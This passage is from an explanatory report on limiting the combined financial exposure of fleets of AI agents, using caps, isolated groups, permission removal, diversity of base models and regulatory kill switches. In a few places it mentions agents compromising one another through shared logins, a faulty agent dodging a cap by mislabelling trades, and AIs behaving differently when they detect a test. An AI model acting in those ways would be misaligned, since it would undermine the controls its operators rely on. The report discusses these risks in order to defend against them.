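|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The ledger refuses anything that would exceed the cap | Correct work stops too |
| Slowdown | Above a set level, the ledger grants fewer requests per minute | The total keeps rising |
| Human approval | Above a set level, a person decides on each action | A large fleet produces more requests than people can check |
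| Staggered thresholds | Different groups of agents stop at different levels | A fault in the last group can use up the remaining room |

Only the hard stop guarantees the cap, so the other responses should start below the cap. Suppose the ledger slows the payment agents once they reach $400,000. The remaining $100,000 covers 20 payments of $5,000, which the fleet could make in one second at full speed. At one payment a minute, it lasts 20 minutes, which gives someone time to check the invoices. The participation breaker in Kohli's simulations is a slowdown of this kind.

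In *Concordat*, an agent can request human approval but cannot grant it, which is the right division of roles. However, the number of requests can be too large for one person to check quickly, since 300 payments at three minutes each would take 15 hours. A shared fault is still easy to find in a small sample because it affects so many payments. If 60% of the payments are wrong, a person who checks five at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. That person should read the original invoices, not another agent's summary of them.

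Staggered thresholds let a firm decide which work stops first. For example, agents that buy office supplies could stop at 70% of the cap, and agents that pay small suppliers could continue to 100%. Staggering also keeps the whole fleet from stopping at once, much as varied risk rules kept Kohli's simulated agents from all selling on the same day.

Any response other than a hard stop has to be faster than the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee give an illustrative example of a faulty trading agent that would exceed its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor needs about 35 checks to detect the fault reliably. If it checks every tenth of a second, it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, but if it checks every 30 seconds, the alarm comes after more than 17 minutes, which is too late however well people respond.

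#### When stopping does harm

Stopping every agent at once can cause a loss. Suppose a trading agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell a matching futures contract to protect against a fall in price. If the ledger stops it between the two trades, the firm is exposed to that fall. If the ledger stops a thousand such agents at that point, the firm could have $1 billion of unprotected shares. A stop can also hurt outsiders. Suppliers may not get paid, and if a fleet normally makes many of the offers to buy in a market, sellers may find few buyers.

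A firm can design the stop to reduce this harm. The ledger can reserve room for both trades before the agent makes the first, so that the cap never stops the agent halfway. The firm can also block only actions that add exposure and still allow those that reduce it, such as cancelling an order or selling part of an unwanted position. But it must check that each such action actually reduces the fleet's total, because otherwise a faulty agent could get around the cap by labelling any trade as a reduction.

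### Knight Capital's missing limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading. The fault did not involve AI, but the case clearly shows what can happen without a limit that covers the whole firm. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

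Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had once counted the shares already traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the first orders with that switch arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did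 not own.

Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit.

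Knight lost about seven cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. If the router had stopped at $2 million of these positions, the loss at that rate would have been about $140,000, and probably less, because smaller trades move prices less.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions grow when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that Knight had sent and the exchanges had not yet filled. A ledger with reservations avoids that gap because it counts an action before it happens.

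Knight's staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this made it worse by starting the old function on those servers too. They had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A firm that finds a fault in its agents may likewise want to go back to the previous model version, but that version may not work with the current prompts and tools. It is safer to stop the agents first and test the old version before using it.

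The trades also hurt other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A cap that takes effect late does not reduce the exposure a firm already has, so Knight still had to close its positions after the router stopped.

### The market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges or similar platforms. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule is the closest working precedent for a fleet limit because it requires automatic limits on a firm's total exposure as well as on single orders.

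*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set limits in advance for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". For a company with AI agents, the same principle would mean that neither the agents nor the vendor that sells them could raise the cap.

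The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), written by its staff, deal with several problems that a fleet would also have:

- A broker that uses separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them. A company whose agents pay through two banks would otherwise have two caps of $500,000 and a real limit of $1 million.
- If any electronic system helps to carry out a trade, the check before the trade must be automatic too.
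- A broker may use another firm's control software, but it has to examine that software itself and cannot rely on the supplier's assurances.
- The rule sets no dollar amounts. The broker chooses its limits, but should be prepared to explain why it chose them and how it makes sure they remain suitable.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes regular testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

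Knight shows how such a review can fail. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It made changes meant to prevent that particular error but did not check whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system.

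### Separating agents into isolated groups

A cap limits what the agents can do, but they can still affect one another. When one compromised agent can compromise others, for example through shared logins, a firm can limit the spread by dividing the fleet into isolated groups.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far such a failure spreads from a single agent. Let β be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises directly. If every agent shares logins with ten others and an attack passes along each connection 20% of the time, β is 2. Below 1, the outbreak dies out after a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a large share S of the fleet, which satisfies

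S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The equation comes from calculating the share of agents that escape. If a share S is compromised, the average agent has βS connections that would carry the attack to it. In a large, randomly connected fleet, an agent has no such connection with probability e^(−βS). This probability must equal the share that escapes, 1 − S.

For β = 2, S is about 80%. If the firm divides the fleet into four equal groups with no connections between them, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach about 80% of that group, or 20% of the fleet. With 16 groups, it can reach about 5% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of a randomly connected fleet of 4,000 agents agree closely with the formula, but no one has tested the formula on a real fleet.

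The result assumes that agents have as many connections inside their group as they used to have across the fleet. If a firm instead divided the fleet into four random groups and cut the connections between them, each agent would lose about three quarters of its connections, and β would fall from 2 to 0.5. A single compromised agent could then no longer start a large outbreak. In real fleets, agents in one department probably already share most of their logins with each other, so the firm should measure β again after dividing them.

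Isolating groups of agents protects the fleet much less if several groups are hit at once. An attacker who gets into two of the four groups can reach 40% of the fleet, and one who gets into all four can reach 80% again. Nagaraj and Lee accept this limit. It is serious for a fleet that shares one base model, because an attack that works on one group will probably work on the others.

The groups also have to be separated along every route by which a compromise can spread. Suppose a firm separates the logins but lets agents in different groups message each other, and each compromised agent compromises 1.6 others on average. By Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, a large outbreak would then reach at least 64% of the fleet, however many groups there are. Agents that need to communicate across groups could send structured data, such as an order number and an amount, instead of free text that might contain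 instructions.

Isolating groups of agents works well with quotas, though it does not prevent a shared fault, which can affect groups that are not connected. If each of the four groups can make at most $125,000 of unverified payments, an outbreak in one group can cost at most $125,000, and a fault shared by all four can cost at most $500,000.

### Removing permissions

Nagaraj and Lee use an illustrative agent to show why a firm has to remove permissions for irreversible actions. The agent's irreversible errors cost at least $50,000 each and occur in about 0.59% of sessions under the worst conditions they consider. The firm wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. Even if the firm prevents or repairs every other loss, irreversible errors bring that average to nearly $30,000 when each costs the minimum. In the simulation, where most cost more, the average is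 about $148,000.

Nagaraj and Lee's proof assumes that review can never stop an irreversible action. If that is true, more reviewers and better repair tools cannot reduce the $148,000, so the firm must remove the permission or accept a higher limit. In their example, the cheapest acceptable combination of controls makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention costs several times as much per unit as the other controls.

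Many firms have review that sometimes stops an action in time. Nagaraj and Lee note that if it does so with probability q, the loss shrinks to 1 − q times its original size. Review can then partly replace removing permissions, but to bring the $148,000 loss below $2,500, reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of the irreversible errors. They may stop far fewer during a shared fault, when hundreds of agents send requests at once, so a firm should measure q under those conditions.

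A small failure rate also adds up over many sessions. In another of their simulations, review could block irreversible actions, but about 0.066% of sessions still ended with one that review missed. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 irreversible errors.

A delay can be a good compromise between review and removal. If payments to a new supplier leave the bank an hour after the agent orders them, the company can cancel them during that hour. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention, because they change what the agent can do. But a delay helps only if it is longer than the time the company needs to notice the error and react, so an hour's delay on a Saturday night is no use if nobody looks until Monday.

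Removing a permission can have little effect on a fleet's work. In the coding fleet described earlier, 180 of the 300 agents could delete production databases, and together they could destroy six databases. Few programming tasks require deleting one, so the company could take the permission away from all 180 agents and have two employees delete a database together when necessary. The payment agents can't do their job without permission to make payments. The company can still limit them to bank accounts that a person has approved, which prevents most thefts but not overpayments to real suppliers.

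### Testing the cap

#### A simulated shared fault

The most direct test causes a shared fault on purpose, using a copy of the bank connection that records payments without sending money. The first round should use simple scripts instead of AI agents. A thousand scripts each request $5,000 at the same instant, and exactly 100 requests should succeed. The testers then lose some of the bank's replies, send requests twice and restart the ledger in the middle of a request. After each trial, they compare the ledger's total with the test bank's own record, because a faulty ledger may show a total within the cap when the actual payments exceed it.

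Scripts are useful because the cap must hold whatever the agents do. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test, but a script cannot detect one. The second round uses the real agents and staff. The testers give the agents invoices in an unfamiliar format and record how many agents err, how soon someone notices and whether that person knows how to stop the fleet.

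The drill should combine several problems. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a moderate attack that worsened all the inputs at once exceeded every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, whereas some severe changes to a single input broke only one limit. A company could test a false invoice, a slow ledger and an absent manager on the same day. It can also run a reverse stress test, as banks do, by starting from a loss that would close the company and working out what would have to go wrong for its agents to cause it. This can uncover faults that nobody would have put on a list of scenarios.

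#### Staged release of updates

A firm should give a new model version to a few agents first. If 50 of the thousand payment agents receive an update that makes them misread invoices, the company loses at most $200,000 in a day instead of $4 million. The company can also give those 50 agents a small budget of their own within the fleet's cap.

Knight had released its new code in stages too, over several days beginning on 27 July. This did not reveal the fault, because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August. A staged release therefore needs to last until the new version has handled every important type of case. For payment agents, those may include the unusual invoices that arrive at the end of a month. The company can shorten the wait by testing the new version on invoices from earlier months.

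#### Testing again after each change

Nagaraj and Lee recommend that a firm revalidate its agents whenever the base model changes, since an update can alter how often they err, how severe the errors are and how well the controls work. The same applies to changes in prompts and tools. Firms should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, so that an update cannot reach the whole fleet before they have tested it.

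Changes to the ledger or the bank connection also require a new test. Knight made its old function dangerous by moving the function's counter in 2005, and the fault went unnoticed for seven years. The simple scripts from the drill can run automatically after every change, so there is little reason to wait for an annual review.

#### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

The final test compares two estimates of the fleet's risk. The bottom-up estimate starts from the register and adds up what the agents could do and what their controls could stop. The top-down estimate ignores these details and uses past incidents to predict losses from a few easily observed factors, such as the number of attacks, the share of agents on one model and the number of steps between human checks. A lasting difference suggests that one estimate has missed something, such as a login that the register doesn't list.

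Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with simulated data. The observed factors explained 95% of the variation in the bottom-up risk when they included everything that mattered, but only 53% when a hidden factor also affected the risk. They treat the unexplained part as a measure of the missing risk, which the firm should investigate before it adjusts either estimate to match the other.

The comparison is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a firm's records include no fleet-wide failure, both estimates can agree and still be too low.

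## Whether using several models lowers the exposure

Besides capping its total loss, a company could make joint failure less likely by running its agents on two or more base models and limiting the share of work that any one model does. A bad update, or an attack tailored to one model, would then affect only part of the fleet. An outage at one provider would leave agents that use other providers' models working. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail at the same time.

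### A fleet on two models

Suppose the company splits its thousand payment agents equally between two models. Each model misreads invoices on one day in a hundred, and on that day every agent using it overpays by $4,000. In the last column of the table, when one model misreads invoices, there is a 60% chance that the other does too.

| | One model | Two models, unrelated faults | Two models, partly shared faults |
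|---|---|---|---|
| Days a year with a loss | 3.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Days a year with a loss of $4 million | 3.7 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Average loss per day | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Largest loss in a day | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |

On the other loss days, only one model fails and the company loses $2 million. The average daily loss does not change, because each agent is as reliable as before. A $4 million loss happens once in 27 years if the faults are unrelated, but still about twice a year if they are partly shared. In the partly shared case, the standard deviation of the daily loss falls by only 11%.

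The largest possible loss is the same in every column, so adding a second model does not in itself justify raising the fleet limit, but it can if the most damaging fault cannot affect both models. Under the retailer's scenarios, its purchasing agents could hold up to $4 million of authority given the risk of a bad update, and up to $6.7 million given the risk of a false report of a shortage. With two models, a bad update reaches only one model's agents, so the $4 million limit applies to each model separately, while a false report can still mislead agents on both. If the retailer has already ruled out theft, it can raise the total from $4 million to $6.7 million, with equal limits per agent, provided that neither model's agents hold more than $4 million, or 60% of the total.

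The cap on a model's share should limit spending authority rather than the number of agents, because a few agents with high limits can lose more than many with low ones. The ledger that enforces the fleet limit can also enforce this cap if it records which model each reservation belongs to. During an outage, managers will want to move all the work to the model that still runs, which would break the cap. Work that would exceed the cap has to wait or go to people.

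### Why a better shared algorithm can give worse results

The dangers described so far all begin with a fault, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works normally. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Both methods make mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

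If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking of candidates, so the second firm to hire gets the next person on it. When the algorithm underrates a good candidate, both firms miss someone an independent evaluator might have noticed.

Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to the firm that hires them. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain under the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.

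| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | $124,100 | $122,700 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $128,200 | $123,900 |

A firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gains $123,900, less than the $124,100 each would gain if both used humans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's top candidate must be better on average than its second candidate. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

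The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually gains the same either way. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator would gain more if its rival used a human too, so both firms would be better off if both used humans. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly more, although each firm then strictly prefers the algorithm.

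The loss in the table is only 0.2%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. The effect disappears under some other assumptions about ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) also shows that the harm is bounded. For any number of firms and algorithms, the best achievable total is at most twice the total firms get when each acts in its own interest. The proof assumes, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

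Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using real CVs and simulated job markets. Of the markets where firms used language models, those where every firm used the same randomly chosen model were the worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. Markets where firms used the latest models from five companies did best, ahead of those with a random mix of models. The latest models made more similar errors, but each was more accurate.

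The theory applies only to agents that compete for the same limited things, such as job candidates or underpriced shares. The payment agents do not compete in this way, because paying one supplier correctly takes nothing away from another agent.

### Evidence that different models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared wrong answers across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The 60% figure comes from 71 models, although Gradient Institute attributes it to the whole study. For the other 349, which answered questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

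The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These figures show how often wrong answers match, not how often two models both get a question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the latter directly. On a test of 330 mathematics questions, all 67 models from 21 providers failed the same 17 questions, or 5.2%. The best single model failed 16.4%, so nearly a third of its failures were on questions that every other model also failed.

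Chen had predicted a rate of 2.3% from how often each pair of models failed together. The prediction already allowed for the similarity between models, since 67 unrelated models would practically never all fail at once. Pairs gave too low a figure because some questions defeat every model. Chen describes this with the formula

Chance that all models fail = π + (1 − π)a^m

Here π is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a is each model's error rate on the rest, and m is the number of models. If π is 5% and a is 10%, a single model fails on 14.5% of questions. Two models both fail on about 6%, and ten models all fail on about 5%. Adding a second model achieves most of the possible reduction, and adding more cannot bring the shared failure rate below π.

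With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Flawed test questions may also account for some of the failures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Flawed questions sometimes led nearly all the models to choose the same answer, which was marked wrong.

How often all the models fail together also depends on the kind of task. In Chen's data, each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. A model can guess correctly from a list, but an agent reading an amount from an invoice has no list, so the second result is a better guide to its work. Among 63 hard programming problems, there were 5 that none of the 18 models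 solved.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a firm's choice. In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes the first agent passed on. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, and two other arrangements of agents showed the same effect. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably reduce it further.

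The fact that two models come from different providers is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in the other, and Ross and colleagues found no significant effect in their trading panel. But a second provider protects against outages and bad updates at the first. A firm should look for a second model from another provider, then choose the one whose errors overlap least with the first model's in the firm's own tests.

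### Kohli's formula for provider shares

Kohli gives a formula for how much variety a group of agents gains from using several providers. The formula divides the variation in agents' opinions into three parts. A share h is specific to each agent and its client. The rest comes from the models, with a share c of it common to all providers and the remainder specific to one provider.

Two agents on the same provider have everything in common except the personal part, so the correlation between their opinions is 1 − h. Two agents on different providers have only the common part, so their correlation is (1 − h)c. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. The average correlation is then

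(1 − h)[H + (1 − H)c] = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

In a large group, the effective number of agents is 1 divided by the average correlation:

Effective number = 1 / ((1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H])

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' trading experiment. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, so H is 0.66 for consumers. Businesses spread their spending more evenly across providers. The last column of the table shows the result if agents have no personal part.

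| Provider shares | H | Effective number (h = 0.4) | Effective number (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Two equal providers | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Business spending | 0.28 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Ten equal providers | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Perfect diversity | 0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Even if every agent used a different provider, millions of them would vary only as much as 3.5 independent investors, because the models' opinions have a part in common. The last column is a better guide for payment agents, which share one template and have no clients whose circumstances differ. A company that split these agents equally between two providers instead of using one would raise the effective number only from 1.0 to 1.4.

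These results depend heavily on c, which comes from seven models in one experiment. They also describe everyday opinions, not rare faults.

### Which faults a second model protects against

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk of a shared fault, so society has to limit in advance how much it depends on any single model. Kohli partly disagrees, because spreading agents across ten providers did not reduce market-wide selling in his simulations. The two papers disagree mainly because they consider different faults.

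| Cause of joint failure | Do several models help? |
|---|---|
| Outage or bad update at one provider | Yes |
| Attack tailored to one model | Yes, if it fails on the others |
| Inputs that are hard for every model | Partly |
| False data that every agent reads | Very little |
| The same risk rule in every agent | No |
| Agents that rely on each other more under stress | No |

Kohli's simulations support the first row. A false opinion at a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the stock index by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.67% for a provider with 40% and 0.19% for one with 10%. But when the same error reached every provider, the fall was about as large with ten equal providers as with one dominant provider.

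Halving the largest provider's share reduced the price fall by only about a third, because price effects grow with the square root of the amount traded. The payment company would benefit more, because halving the number of agents on a faulty model halves the total they overpay.

Nagaraj and Lee accept the last row of the table. Their strongest argument for a cap concerns deliberate attacks. An attacker earns more from a trick that fools more agents, but the trick may not cost more to develop. Suppose a trick costs $300,000 to develop and earns $500 from each agent it fools. If 1,000 agents run on one model, the attacker makes a profit of $200,000. If half of them run on a model that resists the trick, the trick earns only $250,000, which is less than it costs to develop. A cap on each model's share can therefore prevent some attacks as well as limit the damage from others. It would not deter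 an attacker whose trick works on both models, such as a persuasive false message.

A cap on each model's share is therefore worthwhile for faults that start inside one model or at its provider. A firm should first check which fault determines its fleet limit. If the retailer's tightest limit came from the false shortage report, adding a second model would not let the retailer grant its agents any more authority.

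### Using the second model as a checker

The company could have the second model check every payment instead of giving it half the work. With the partly shared faults in the first example, the company would then lose money only on the 2.2 days a year when both models misread the invoices. Splitting the work leaves the average loss at $40,000 a day, while checking every payment would lower it to $24,000, or less if the models sometimes misread the same invoice differently, because the check would catch those errors too.

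Using a second model to check payments roughly doubles the use of AI models, and a person has to resolve each disagreement. An outage at either provider would also stop every payment. A company that cares most about wrong payments should use the second model as a checker, and one that cares most about outages should split the work between the two models.

A checker can also make the first model look better than it is. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The company should measure the checker's performance on invoices whose correct amounts people have already established.

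### What a second model costs

The second model may be worse than the first. If it misreads invoices on 1.5% of days instead of 1%, the split fleet's average daily loss rises from $40,000 to $50,000. That adds about $3.7 million a year, nearly as much as the loss from one day on which the whole fleet fails.

Combining the models' answers doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen tried all 455 groups of three models from a pool of 15. On a hard test, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models were about equally good, votes among three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best model. On a second test, this gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

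Each added model also means more work, because the firm has to retest every model after each update, adapt its prompts to each one, and measure again how often the models fail together. The number of pairs to compare rises from one with two models to ten with five. Gradient Institute warns that variety may make individual agents less consistent or less efficient. Since most of the benefit in Chen's formula comes from the second model, few firms will have a good reason to add a third or fourth to lower their exposure.

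Each additional model gives attackers another target. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a trick that works on a given model, and the chances are independent, using two models raises the chance of at least one success to 19%. The firm benefits from the second model only if a successful trick can reach less money. If agents on both models share one budget, the second model makes a loss more likely but no smaller, unless the ledger also enforces a separate cap for each model.

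## Limits that span firms: regulators, model providers and insurers

A firm's ledger counts only that firm's agents. Suppose a hundred investment firms run trading agents on the same base model, and each firm lets its agents sell up to $20 million of a certain bond a day. That is only 4% of the $500 million of the bond that investors normally trade in a day. But if a false news story leads all the agents to sell, they can sell $2 billion, four times the normal volume, without any firm's ledger blocking an order.

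A shared pool of $100 million would cap the firms' joint sales at 20% of normal volume without cutting each firm's limit to $1 million, but someone outside the hundred firms would have to run it. The table compares three candidates.

| | What it can see | What it can enforce | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulator | Trades and reports of the firms it supervises | Binding limits and trading halts | A record of which base model made each decision |
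| Model provider | Requests to its own model from all its customers | Slower service, staged updates, refusal of service | The amounts at stake, and any view of rival models |
| Insurer | What customers disclose when they buy cover | Caps on payouts, exclusions, conditions for cover | A live view of the agents, and any power to stop them |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces such gaps to the AI supply chain. A model's developer doesn't know how customers will use it, and a bank that uses it may never learn of weaknesses the developer knows about, because the bank's suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks appear only when several companies' components work together, so no supplier knows about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also hold developers and integrators responsible for risks that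 they create and could prevent. They also argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective once AI acts on its own, which supports setting limits in advance.

### What the Bank of England has proposed

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. If it became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was using simulations to study herding by AI agents, and that it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that its approach was "wait-and-see".

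In June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech called *Agents of change* to a European Central Bank forum. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If it did, agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could make prices swing more in a crisis. Breeden concluded that authorities have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

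The speech named three things for the Bank to explore in its simulations:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough;
- whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals;
- whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

The Bank is developing the simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden raised the kill switch as a subject for research, not as a firm proposal, and did not say what would trigger it or how it would identify AI agents' orders. Even so, Seers (2026) of Reuters saw the speech as a potential change of course, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden said those rules "were not built to contemplate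 autonomous agents".

In September 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

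In a speech that month called *Principals and Agents*, Hall also warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He had also warned of collusion and volatility in 2024, when he said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports. Personal responsibility gives managers a reason to test their own firm's agents, but it does little about the bond example, where the head of trading at each of the hundred firms kept to a sensible limit.

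#### What a kill switch would and would not do

A fleet limit restricts the damage beforehand, whereas a kill switch acts only after the trouble has started. US exchanges already halt trading across the market when share prices fall 7% in a day. Kohli included this rule in his simulations and concludes that such halts remain necessary but act late. A kill switch triggered by the volume of agents' sales could act sooner than one triggered by falling prices.

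A switch that stops only agents would also need a way to identify them. The EU's trade-reporting rules already require an investment firm to identify the algorithm behind a decision. But each firm assigns its own codes, so the reports don't show when agents at different firms run on the same base model. A standard code for each base model would let regulators add up the trades made by its agents and stop those agents without stopping agents that run on other models.

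Switching off every agent would also remove their offers to buy. Blocking only their sales would keep those offers, but it would stop agents from selling even for good reasons, such as accurate bad news.

#### Preparing for many firms to fail together

Breeden also wants authorities to treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely than before, and to improve their tests for it. She asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as a Ukrainian programme has aimed to make possible since 2022, or whether key firms need completely separate backup systems. Breeden was mainly discussing cyberattacks, but the same question arises if a base model fails. A backup system or a second bank that relied on the same base model would not be separate.

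A national regulator can't solve this alone, because firms in many countries use the same models. Breeden therefore calls for cooperation through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The FSB's 2024 report on AI recommended that authorities close gaps in their data on how firms use AI, assess whether existing rules are adequate, and improve their ability to supervise that use. Authorities would need better data before setting an aggregate limit, because they can't choose a sensible one without knowing the total exposure. On 10 June 2026 the FSB began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly.

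### Rules on dependence on one supplier

Some financial rules already deal with many firms depending on one technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It requires a firm to:

- keep a register of its contracts for technology services, which supervisors can inspect;
- consider, before signing a contract for an important function, whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same or a closely connected one;
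- have a plan for leaving the supplier of an important function without disrupting its business.

European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the financial system. They can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and impose penalties on those that do not cooperate.

Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must manage the risks to those services, test whether it can keep providing them and report serious incidents. Banks and other firms remain responsible for their own dependence on the supplier. In April 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee was pressing the government to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime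 by the end of the year, according to the news summary *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

These rules suit an outage better than a mistake that agents make at many firms at once. If a provider's model stops working, a hundred banks lose a service, and their exit plans and the supplier's tests should help. If the model works normally and its agents at a hundred firms sell the same bond after reading a false story, the supplier has still provided its service. A bad model update falls between these cases because the service is available but gives wrong results.

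Neither DORA, which the EU adopted in 2022, nor the UK rules of January 2025 cap how much a firm or a market may do through one base model. DORA's preamble rejects rigid caps on dependence on technology suppliers because they might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom of contract. The UK rules set standards for suppliers' services but don't limit how many firms may use those services or for what. Firms outside the EU and the UK, or outside finance, would have to check their own rules.

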